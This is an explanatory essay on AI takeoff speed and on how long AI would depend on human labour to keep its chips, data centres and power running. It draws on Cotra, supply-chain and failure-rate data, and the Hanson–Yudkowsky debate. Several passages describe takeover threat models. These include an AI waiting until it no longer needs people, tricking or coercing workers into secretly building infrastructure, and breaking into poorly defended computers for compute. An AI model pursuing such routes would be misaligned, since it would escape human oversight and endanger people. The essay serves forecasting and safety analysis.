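# Takeoff speed and how long human-level AI would still need people to run its hardware

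## What takeoff, human-level AI and self-sufficiency mean

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It begins with human-level AI, which can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. It ends with superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Both terms describe cognitive ability, so an AI could meet either definition without being able to splice a cable or change a bearing in a turbine. The computers that AI runs on depend on people who do that sort of work every day. There is therefore a further milestone after human-level AI, when AI systems could use the machines they control to keep their own hardware running without human help. The interval is the time from human-level AI to that milestone. Forecasters disagree widely about its length, partly because they use terms differently.

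### Takeoff speed

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of rival usages, gives Bostrom's end point of takeoff as intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined.

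Behind the three speeds is a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement. Crossover concerns only who does the improving, so an AI well past it might still depend on people for all its chips and electricity. Bostrom counted hardware as a potentially easy route to more intelligence because a project can buy more of it, which assumes that someone is selling it.

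Other writers use the same words for different timescales. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff could meet that definition and still be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. A recent author who writes "slow" may therefore not mean decades.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, relates takeoff speed to physical technology in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), a post in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. On the fast view, AI that automates AI research improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, then makes centuries' worth of progress in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the same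 feedback loop starts only once machines have also taken over the physical work of making AI hardware, so the whole process takes years.

If the fast view is right, superintelligence arrives while mines and power stations still run on human labour, and the time until self-sufficiency depends on how quickly it can replace that labour. If the slow view is right, AI replaces much of that labour before superintelligence arrives. A slow takeoff takes longer to reach superintelligence, but could then leave only a short interval before self-sufficiency.

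### One chip, from quartz to a powered data centre

The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI hardware: mines, materials, chip factories and their machines, data centres, power plants, transport and repair. Following a single chip through the stack gives some idea of its size.

A chip starts as quartz. An electric arc furnace heats the quartz with carbon to produce silicon that is about 98% pure, which is pure enough for steelmaking but not for electronics. MKS's *Silicon Wafer Production* describes the steps from there to a finished wafer. Refiners grind the silicon to powder, react it with hydrogen chloride to make a gas, distil the gas until its main impurities are down to a few parts per billion, and deposit solid silicon from it onto hot rods. They melt the purified silicon at more than 1,400°C, lower a seed crystal into the melt and pull it up at a few centimetres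 an hour, so one large cylindrical crystal grows beneath it. They then saw the crystal into thin slices, which they grind, etch and polish into wafers.

The crucible that holds the melt must be pure, or it would contaminate the melt. The American Ceramic Society reports that Spruce Pine, a mining district in North Carolina, supplies roughly 70–90% of the world's high-purity quartz for these crucibles, each of which is used only once. Crystal growers learn their craft as apprentices to master growers.

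The wafers then go to a chip factory, or fab. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab holds 1,200 production tools costing millions of dollars each and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. It costs about $10 billion and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build. For the finest patterns, the fab needs a machine that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Each machine weighs 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts, according to TRUMPF, which builds the laser inside. Zeiss makes the optics.

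Making an AI chip takes more than a patterned wafer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists logic wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and a packaging step in which TSMC joins the two on a thin silicon wiring layer. A shortage of any of these limits the output of finished chips.

The finished chip goes into a rack. NVIDIA says its NVL72 system, which links 72 AI processors through more than 5,000 copper cables, contains 1.2 million parts, and that more than 150 factories and 200 partner companies take part in making such systems. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts the power draw of a 72-processor rack at about 125 kilowatts, compared with 12 to 20 for most data-centre racks. Ten thousand of these racks would need 1.25 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, not counting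 cooling. The data centre also depends on the grid, with its transformers and turbines, and on a supply of water. The bottom row of a layer-by-layer chart of the supply chain by the organisation Globaïa shows raw materials, including copper, germanium, rare earths, tin and sugarcane.

The boundary between this stack and the rest of the economy is not obvious. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from everything else. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take on the thousands of upstream jobs that nobody has much reason to automate one at a time.

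### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) defines the milestone at the end of the interval, a self-sufficient AI population. An AI population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if, should every human drop dead, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely."

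A clever enough model therefore does not qualify by itself. An AI might be able to run every power station on Earth through robots, but if nobody has installed the robots, people still do the maintenance. If those people died, the AI would have to build and deploy machines before the grid failed. Cotra allows that it might find an ingenious way to do this, but it would not have been self-sufficient when they died. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar test as a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his version, which Coinlive reports, all humans disappear, the AI is put into a robot body, and it qualifies if it could carry on civilisation. Cotra's test differs in counting only the robots that already exist.

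Cotra regards it as an advantage that this combines what AI can do with what companies have installed, though one could object that these are separate questions. She expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. This is because the industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt technology, AI companies already automate their own research as hard as they can, and they could take over the work of slower suppliers. She also rightly calls the matter an open research problem, since her evidence comes mostly from software firms and chip designers, while the stack also includes mines and power lines. Somebody who expects installation to take twenty years will put self-sufficiency far later than Cotra does, even if they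 agree with her about what AI can do.

Cotra complains that the term "AGI" has become vague. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and people interpret "most" and "work" very differently. Around the start of 2026, some commentators held that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, already qualified. Cotra disagreed because it could not yet do things like run a vending machine at a profit, but she did not think the dispute mattered much. Her own milestone is whether the AI's hardware would keep running and multiplying after everyone had died, which depends on what would happen rather than on how a term is defined. She thinks it more likely than not that AI will reach this milestone within ten years, and she suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that absurd. Even this milestone would be hard to date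 exactly, since there would probably be a period when a few people still did odd jobs producing and running the hardware and nobody knew how replaceable they were.

### Where the clock stops

Forecasts that seem to be about self-sufficiency can describe three different conditions. The least demanding is survival on existing hardware, where the AI keeps the power on and the buildings cool, and repairs what it can from spare parts, but makes no new chips. The second is replacement, which means making new hardware as fast as the old wears out, and the third is growth, which means making it faster than that.

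Survival, replacement and growth differ in how chip production compares with chip failures. Let *K* be the number of working chips, *w* the fraction that fail each year and *P* the number of new chips made each year. The stock changes by *P* − *wK* a year. In survival, *P* is zero. If a fifth of the chips failed every year (a figure chosen only for illustration), about a third would still work after five years and about a tenth after ten. In replacement, *P* equals *wK*, which is two million chips a year for a stock of ten million at the same failure rate. In growth, *P* exceeds *wK*.

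Getting *P* above zero is probably the hardest part. It takes the whole chain, including the crucibles and the 180-tonne lithography machines. A small AI population could not get by with a proportionally small chain, because even one fab needs its 1,200 tools. After that, growth at first means building more of the same things. Eventually it would also require new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran short.

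Cotra's definition requires growth, but for a while the AIs could multiply without new hardware by compressing themselves into smaller models or running more efficiently, so that more copies fit on each chip. She expects these savings to run out eventually. Weaker definitions allow the stack to still need some people, but fewer or less skilled ones. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thought this was possible in theory and hoped people would not put up with it.

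### Where the clock starts

The start of the interval is defined just as loosely. Some forecasters start it at automated AI research. Cotra's test for this, in another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, is whether the leading AI company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired its entire technical staff. Others start it when AI can do all remote work, meaning anything a person can do through a computer and a telephone. This includes law, accounting and chip design as well as AI research, but no physical work. Still others start it at superintelligence. The choice would matter little in a fast takeoff, where these points might all fall within a few months, but in a slow one they could be years apart.

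Imagine two forecasters who agree about every event to come. Both expect automated AI research in year 0, AI that can do all remote work in year 2 and superintelligence in year 3. Both think AI could survive without people from year 6, replace its hardware from year 9 and expand it from year 11. Asked for the length of the interval in years, they could truthfully give any of these answers:

| Clock starts at | Stops at survival | Stops at replacement | Stops at growth |
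|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| All remote work | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Superintelligence | 3 | 6 | 8 |

One of them reports eleven years and the other three, so they appear to disagree. Real forecasts show the same effect. Cotra estimates that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She also notes in Planned Obsolescence that the people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean a milder sort of AGI, which makes the takeoff they expect after it look longer.

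### Why the interval matters

During this interval, AI depends on people who can refuse to work, stop shipping parts or turn off the power. An AI that wanted humanity gone would also have a practical reason to wait, because its hardware would soon fail without people to maintain it. This is the main reason Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, chose to forecast self-sufficiency.

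Dependence on people gives only limited protection. It prevents AI systems from successfully wiping out humanity, but Cotra thinks they might well take control of the world, and keep it, while people still did essential physical jobs. They might also trick or coerce people into building the infrastructure that would end the dependence, perhaps in secret. The risk depends heavily on how many workers the stack still needs. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra guessed that it needs tens of millions today. Once that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she argued, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could keep the machines running against everyone else's wishes.

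## What people still do to keep AI hardware running

Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of workers across the whole production stack. Only a small share of them work in data centres, since even a very large site employs hundreds. But data centres have unusually good records, because companies that train AI models have begun to publish what goes wrong.

### What breaks in a data centre

An AI server typically holds eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculating, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cables. To train a large model, a company links thousands of servers that run in sync. If one server stops, the others usually stop too, so operators count interruptions carefully.

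*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The most common cause was the high-bandwidth memory attached to the GPUs (22.9%), followed by devices on the server's internal PCIe connections (18%). Network switches and cables caused 5.3%. Cooling caused only two interruptions out of 678, but that is a poor guide to how reliable cooling would be without maintenance.

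Results from older hardware differ. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, over two and a half years and found GPU memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. Most of their evidence comes from GPUs one generation older than Meta's. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, cites a finding that the newer H100 GPU has uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100, possibly because it has more memory. Failure rates measured on one generation of chips may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

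Network equipment seems to fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where each month 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch fail, and 0.051% of those switches crash or hit a critical error.

Failures are more frequent in larger clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, or about one every three days. An earlier Meta run on up to 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. If the whole job then takes ten minutes to restart, it trains for only eight minutes in every 18. Meta divided the job into groups of several thousand GPUs and restarted only the group with the fault, which raised productive time from 44% to 80%.

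Training is unusually vulnerable to hardware failures, though. Copies of a finished model can each run on their own few servers, so when one server fails, the other copies keep running. For an AI population that only needed to keep running, the important figure would be the number of machines broken at any one time.

Many interruptions involve no broken hardware. *Leto* separates failures that a restart on the same machines can clear from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, restarting cleared 22.7% of failures. A study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73%. These figures are too far apart to give a general estimate, but under either one, a good part of the work doesn't require anyone to touch the hardware. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports similar evidence from the maintenance tickets for a ByteDance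 cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, where 46% of faults were in software, 41% in hardware, and 13% in the building or its environment.

Some of the hardest work is purely mental. In the Meta job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including cases where a chip produced wrong answers without reporting a fault. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. Human-level AI could take over this kind of diagnosis, as well as handle restarts and software faults, but it would still need a person to remove the faulty part.

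### Software finds the fault, a technician fixes it

Google has already automated much of the diagnosis of hardware faults. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google had run for six months in more than 50 clusters. When monitoring software detects a problem with a machine, it takes the machine offline, and stress tests run for many hours. The system combines the results with a map of how the machine's parts connect to identify which of more than 100 replaceable units is probably faulty, then specifies a repair. A technician makes the repair, often just by unplugging a component and plugging it back in, and the tests run again. If several rounds of repair and testing fail, the case goes to expert technicians.

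By choosing the right repair sooner, the system reduced downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on machines with Google's own AI chips. It reduces the number of components people have to handle only where the old rules picked the wrong ones.

People also have to teach the software what faults look like on new hardware. Collecting enough data on a new type of machine to train a strong model from scratch can take over a year, and experts spend many months labelling faults. Google shortens this by reusing what the system has learned from older machines. Human-level AI might need even fewer examples, but the examples come from repairs that technicians have made.

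Data centres need few technicians for their size. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Says 375 Workers Hired for Mount Pleasant Data Center* (2026), Microsoft planned to employ 500 people at the first data centre on a site that its chief executive had announced as the world's most powerful. It expected to employ about 800 once a second was finished. Microsoft estimates that a typical data centre has about 50 full-time employees, according to PBS Wisconsin. Building a data centre takes far more labour than running it. Microsoft (2025) expected construction in Wisconsin to need 12.1 million working hours, or about 6,000 years of full-time work for one person.

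The work done by the few hundred people at each site is awkward for robots. Microsoft's *CRAFT*, the page of its data-centre robotics team, explains that the connectors have tight tolerances, and that loose cables hang in front of them, bend when touched and hide the port from the camera. The team has built a robot that removes and replaces every connector on a switch for NVIDIA's GB200 system. Another robot uses one arm to part the cables with a tool modelled on chopsticks while its other arm plugs in a transceiver, the small module that turns electrical signals into light. These are demonstrations of single tasks, and the team describes the fully automated data centre as a vision for the future.

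Robots that already work in data centres mostly do easier jobs. Fortune (2026) describes robot dogs that patrol sites, film them and raise the alarm about intruders. Boston Dynamics, which makes one of these robots, reports a surge of interest from data centres.

A data centre in orbit would have no resident technicians, so its designers need to estimate the number of repairs in advance. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats robots as the normal means of service. On its more cautious assumptions, which allow for replacing ageing equipment, a one-megawatt cluster needs 323–349 standard service operations a year. At that rate a one-gigawatt site would need around 900 a day, though this is only a rough indication of the workload on the ground because conditions in orbit are different. The study's list of technology still to be developed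 includes service machines with statistically proven reliability and robots that can recover other robots. Robots that can recover other robots would also matter on the ground, because technicians would otherwise have to fix broken repair robots themselves.

### Electricity

GPU faults tend to disable one server at a time. Over 855 days, Delta had eight system-wide outages. They were caused by networks, file systems, maintenance and a tornado that disturbed the power supply, and none by GPU errors. Without people, power would probably be the first thing to fail everywhere.

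Electricity generation on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. This happened in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm pushed up demand and froze power plants (Crump 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). Operators had to cut customers off to reduce demand, but the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, from a normal 60, before they had cut off enough.

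The most detailed estimate of how long a grid would run unattended comes from an unlikely source. Una, an engineer who had spent months in power-plant control rooms, wrote for the newspaper column The Straight Dope and answered a reader who wanted to know how long the electricity would last in a zombie attack. The answer, written soon after the North American blackout of August 2003, goes through the main types of plant in turn:

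| Type of plant | What would stop it | How long it might run unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Fuel bunkers run low and nobody answers alarms | 12–18 hours for many plants |
| Natural gas | Pipelines lose pressure | 1–3 days |
| Nuclear | An event that requires an operator's response | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment failure | Days or weeks |

Coal plants would fare worst without people because people do so much of the work. Bulldozer drivers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold roughly 8 to 24 hours' supply at full output. Control room operators have to respond to an alarm every one to three hours on average.

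The plants also depend on each other. When one shuts down, the rest have to make up the difference. In 2003, more than 265 plants went down within a few hours even though operators were working to contain the damage. Una guessed that, with nobody at work, scattered blackouts would begin within 4–6 hours and most of the United States and Canada would be without power within 24. National Geographic likewise says fossil-fuel plants would shut down within a day without a continuous supply of fuel.

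Una's figure is an old guess. Coal produced about half of American electricity at the time and produces far less now, so the least robust plants matter less. But gas has replaced much of that coal, and gas plants usually keep little fuel on site. A day still seems a reasonable guess for most of the grid, though some areas with a lot of hydroelectric power might last much longer. Data centres have backup generators, which would help until their fuel ran out.

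Official bodies planned for staff shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. NERC (2020), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, described the basic risk as a shortage of the critical staff who operate and maintain it, and warned of delayed maintenance and prolonged outages. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, advised control centres to consider nearby hotels or trailers so that operators could live close to work. E&E News reported in *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst* that the US government suggested utilities keep a reserve force in case they could not reach minimum staffing. These plans were for running the grid with fewer people, and they aimed to avoid ever having none.

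Much of the work of control-room staff is cognitive, such as watching frequencies, answering alarms and deciding which plant should produce more. Human-level AI with access to the controls might do it well, and the grid would then last longer than a day. How much longer would depend on fuel and repairs. Una also considered a slower disaster, in which operators had time to prepare and some kept working. In that case, coal plants would have about 45–60 days' fuel on hand, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before refuelling, which takes many specialists. Hydroelectric plants would run until some essential part wore out. An AI could use the coal only if it could also drive the bulldozers that move it.

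### Chip factories

Moving wafers around a large modern chip factory, or fab, takes little human labour because vehicles on overhead rails carry them between tools in sealed pods. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee supposed that most routine tasks in fabs were already automated, and that people remained largely because machines sometimes need fixing, including in the middle of the night. Toolmakers also send their own engineers to install and service the equipment.

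These people are hard to replace because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, or skill that nobody has written down. A process engineer may know that one machine will develop a particular problem unless it has certain settings. AI Impacts, a research group, describes much of the knowledge in the chip supply chain as local and hard for outsiders to understand. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, as crystal growers do, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

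This is one reason building the same fab in another country does not immediately produce the same chips. In the discussion between Cotra and Lee, Collier mentioned a regular complaint that American efforts to bring chipmaking home have too few workers, and that those available have the wrong training. Lee wondered whether the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge was the main bottleneck, but said he did not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

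He also proposed a thought experiment in which everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. He writes about technology, and this is a guess that no one can test. Still, it shows why an AI running a fab would need both knowledge of which settings to use and skilled hands, human or robotic, to make repairs.

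### How long the existing chips would last

If chip factories stopped production, AI would have to run on existing chips. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs need replacing after a lifetime of about five to seven years, though "lifetime" here can mean two different things.

The first is economic. A company may retire a GPU that still works because a newer one does more calculation with the same electricity and space. An AI that couldn't get new chips would have good reason to keep using the old ones, so their economic lifetime would not limit how long it could run.

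The second is breakdown, which depends less on the chip than on the machine around it. Wen and colleagues note that a machine stops working when a component fails, and each of theirs has more than 100 replaceable units. If units failed at random and lasted 50 years on average, a machine with 100 of them would run for an average of six months before its first failure. At that point, most of its parts, including most of its GPUs, would still work.

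Real machines do better than that but still need frequent attention. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. Meta's figures are similar. If hardware causes 78% of 2.3 daily interruptions per 1,000 servers, about 5% of servers have a hardware-related interruption each month, which is roughly one per server every 18 months.

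If IBM's figures refer to whole machines and nobody repaired any of them, the share still working after *t* months would be (1 − *m*)^*t*, where *m* is the monthly failure rate:

| Monthly failure rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 5% |

This is probably too pessimistic. Some failures need only a reset, which software can often do. Failures also cluster in bad machines. In the Lablup cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. The good machines would therefore last longer than the average suggests. Running them less hard might also help, since failure rates depend partly on workload.

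But small faults can do a lot of damage if nobody deals with them. On Delta, one memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset. The calculation also assumes that power and cooling never fail, but by Una's estimates they would fail almost at once.

A single capable repair robot could change these numbers a lot. It could fix servers using working GPUs and memory from dead ones, so the stock of working servers would shrink only as fast as parts wear out, which is much slower than the rate at which whole machines fail.

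### Mapping the whole stack

Cotra wants somebody to work out, for every layer, how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AIs, and then to track how the number of people falls. She suggested starting with how physically automated TSMC and the power industry are today. The closest existing work may be Globaïa's map, which marks about 400 sites, including mines, fabs and company headquarters, and highlights the 20 most fragile links in the supply chain. But it mainly shows places and risks, while Cotra is asking for a count of workers and the tasks they do.

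*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-repair, spare parts and the upkeep of semiconductor factories. Yamakawa concluded that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology. But he got his difficulty ratings by asking chatbots, so his list is more useful than his time estimate.

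The table below assumes that everyone stopped work at once and that AI had no robots beyond those already installed.

| Layer | What fails first | After how long | How far repair is automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Balance between supply and demand, then fuel | About a day for most of the US and Canada (Una's guess) | Plants correct small faults themselves; people handle fuel and repairs |
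| Data-centre power and cooling | Outside power, then backup generators | When backup fuel runs out; no firm figure for cooling if the power stayed on | Software monitors the equipment; people maintain it |
| Servers, if power stayed on | GPU memory and internal connections | First failures within hours at a large site; perhaps 22–46% of servers in a year | Software finds most faults; technicians replace parts |
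| Network, if power stayed on | Links and switches | About 0.05–0.06% a month at Alibaba | Robots have replaced connectors in demonstrations |
| Chip factories | Outside power, then the condition of the tools | About a day, with the grid; restarting could take decades (Lee's guess) | Machines move the wafers; people repair and adjust the tools |

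## Yudkowsky and Hanson on nanotechnology and self-sufficiency

Putting robots into every one of these layers could take years. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a faster route, in which a superintelligent AI develops molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely and can also copy itself. An AI that had it could make its own power supplies and computers without fabs, mines or technicians, perhaps within weeks of overtaking people. The economist Robin Hanson thought this very unlikely. They argued about it in a series of blog posts, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts with many of the comments.

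### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky started from the idea that self-improvement compounds. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, one of the posts, he compared it to owning a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on how much is already there:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = e^(*mt*)

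Here *m* is the rate of return, and *y* starts at 1. With yearly interest of 10%, $100 pays out $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest, but grows to about $1,745 if they reinvest it. Human knowledge already helps people produce more knowledge, a bit like reinvested interest, but the brains that produce it stay much the same. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be improving the same methods it uses to make improvements.

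Yudkowsky did not think self-improvement always leads to an explosion. A compiler, which translates programs and makes them faster, can speed itself up once, by perhaps 50%, but gains nothing more after that. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, improved some of its own rules and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 1.0006 new ones on average, there are about 400 times as many after 10,000 generations, but at 0.9994 only about 0.25% of them are left. He concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or surpass humanity in weeks or hours, because a gradual rise would need returns to diminish at just the right rate.

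One commenter objected that *m* can take any value and that no value separates slow growth from fast, so the equation can't be used to predict anything until somebody estimates *m*. Yudkowsky never estimated it, since he thought real progress would be too irregular to calculate. When another commenter made a similar complaint, he answered that the speeds people would call gradual are a tiny part of the range of possible speeds, just as most of the universe is too hot or too cold to live in. That would be a good answer if an AI's speed were more or less random, but the AI would begin with human programmers and chips that people make, and these might hold it to something like human speed for a while.

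Yudkowsky also expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. The AI then gets more computers by renting them or by breaking into poorly defended ones across the internet. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself, which would still cut the fifty years to five, and each improvement would help with the next. He expected the real acceleration to begin once AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, which is roughly the point from which some forecasters measure takeoff.

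Even with stolen computers, the AI would still depend on people for electricity. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* similarly said that the AI would rely on humans for a time to build parts for it. To end that reliance, it would need a way to make things itself.

Yudkowsky's idea of nanotechnology comes largely from *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer Eric Drexler worked out designs for molecular factories. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro summarised one of them for Self-Aware Systems (2007). The factory would weigh about a kilogram, sit on a table, run on acetone, air and 1.3 kilowatts of power, and make about a kilogram of products an hour, so it could copy itself in about an hour. If every copy did the same, there would be nearly 17 million factories after a day, together weighing 17,000 tonnes and drawing 22 gigawatts.

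Factories like these would therefore soon need a whole industry to supply them. Yudkowsky argued in *Total Nano Domination* (2008) that they could do most of that industry's work themselves. A car factory needs parts machined by other factories, but a molecular factory can use atoms as its parts, which are available everywhere. If it could make solar cells, it could also power itself. Yudkowsky contrasted this with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted to use better software to develop still better software. However good his software became, Engelbart would still have had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. The owner of a molecular factory might not need to buy either, and could keep expanding without trading with anyone.

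Of the three stopping points, the AI in this scenario would go straight to growth. It would not need to keep the old grid and data centres running for long, because it could build replacements.

But Yudkowsky did not expect such machines to appear overnight if people developed them. A machine might make 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. (Even at 99%, an AI would be in trouble if it had killed everyone who could make that chip.) He also thought Drexler had been too optimistic in assuming that broken components fail visibly, at once and without side effects. Debugging might keep progress gradual even after manufacturing had become easy. *Total Nano Domination* therefore gives a reason to think that nanotechnology would make its owner independent, but not that it would come quickly. The argument for speed depends on a superintelligence doing the design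 work.

The short interval therefore rests on the premise that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology mostly by thinking, with few experiments. Yudkowsky suggested that it might begin by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in 72 hours. Suppose that the AI has to see the result of each order before it can design the next one. Even if its own thinking and the laboratory tests took no time at all, the wait would depend on how many rounds it needed:

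| Rounds, one after another | At three days a round | At one day a round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | 10 days |
| 100 | 10 months | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Nearly 3 years |

The AI could run many experiments at once, but that helps only when it does not need the result of one to plan another. Yudkowsky did not estimate how many rounds of experiments the AI would have to run in sequence. Ten would fit his scenario well, but a thousand would leave the AI dependent on people for years unless it found another way to replace them.

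### Hanson's objection

Hanson had written most of his reply nine years earlier in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999, revised 2001), which argued that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Humans evolved in small tribes that made almost everything they used, and he suspected that people still picture the future that way. Modern wealth comes from specialisation and trade. People in one place get very good at making one product and ship it around the world, and the gains are much larger than the cost of transport. Hanson pointed out that a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to set up than one in space, yet hardly anyone wants to try.

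Hanson applied this to Drexler's factories. At the time, manufacturing made up about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital it used, such as machines, about 5%. He expected control over atoms by itself to make only that 5% cheap. A factory that could make anything, including itself, would also have to automate the rest of manufacturing inside one device, with its own quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. Hanson thought this would require AI far more advanced than any that existed.

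Hanson was just as sceptical that a small group, or a single AI, could improve itself until it took over the world. He argued that advances in one place depend on advances everywhere else. For example, smaller chips keep getting harder to design, and the industry can keep going because a richer world spends more on the problem. A group that cut itself off would lose all that help. To succeed, it would need a field that was powerful enough to beat everyone else and in which progress depended only on earlier progress in that field, and Hanson said the world had not yet seen one.

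During the debate, Hanson added in *Whither Manufacturing?* that production does not always become more local as technology improves, because large plants are often cheaper. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output tends to grow with the volume of its equipment and its cost with the surface area, so cost rises as roughly the two-thirds power of output. A plant with eight times the output then costs about four times as much. Transport costs and the demand for variety favour small plants, and Hanson did not claim to know whether they would outweigh the savings from size. He also noted that producers often do not fully know how they achieve their quality, which is the same problem of tacit knowledge that makes chip factories hard to copy.

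It would be a mistake, though, to treat this as an argument that AI would always need people.

Cotra's test allows an AI population of any size, spread over any area. Ten thousand specialised factories on five continents, shipping parts to each other, would pass if robots did the work in every one. Hanson's argument counts against a tabletop factory that does everything, and it suggests that independence from people would need an industry nearly as big and varied as today's. He also allowed that self-sufficiency is physically possible, and said the question was whether anyone would find it worth the cost. Most companies would not, but an AI that wanted to get rid of people might, because it could not trade with them afterwards.

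### What each side left unanswered

In the comments on *Dreams of Autarky*, Yudkowsky argued that automating one step in a factory brings little benefit while people still do the others, because the factory can't run at full speed until every step is automated. He added that the incentive to automate grows with the number of operations. Nobody could check every transistor in a chip by hand, so chip designers pay whatever it costs to make transistors reliable. He thought a molecular factory would be more like the inside of a chip than a factory floor.

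But he also conceded that it was "extremely plausible" that automation would rise gradually, with human operators looking after larger and larger systems until, in some cases, no operators were left. A gradual rise would keep people involved for some time, at least if humans were developing the technology.

Hanson agreed that automation would probably rise in steps, but said this need not make production local. Different groups might each automate one part of the process and send each other the results. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, even though sending information costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing, and the comparison looks weaker now that people routinely send their hardest computing to large data centres.

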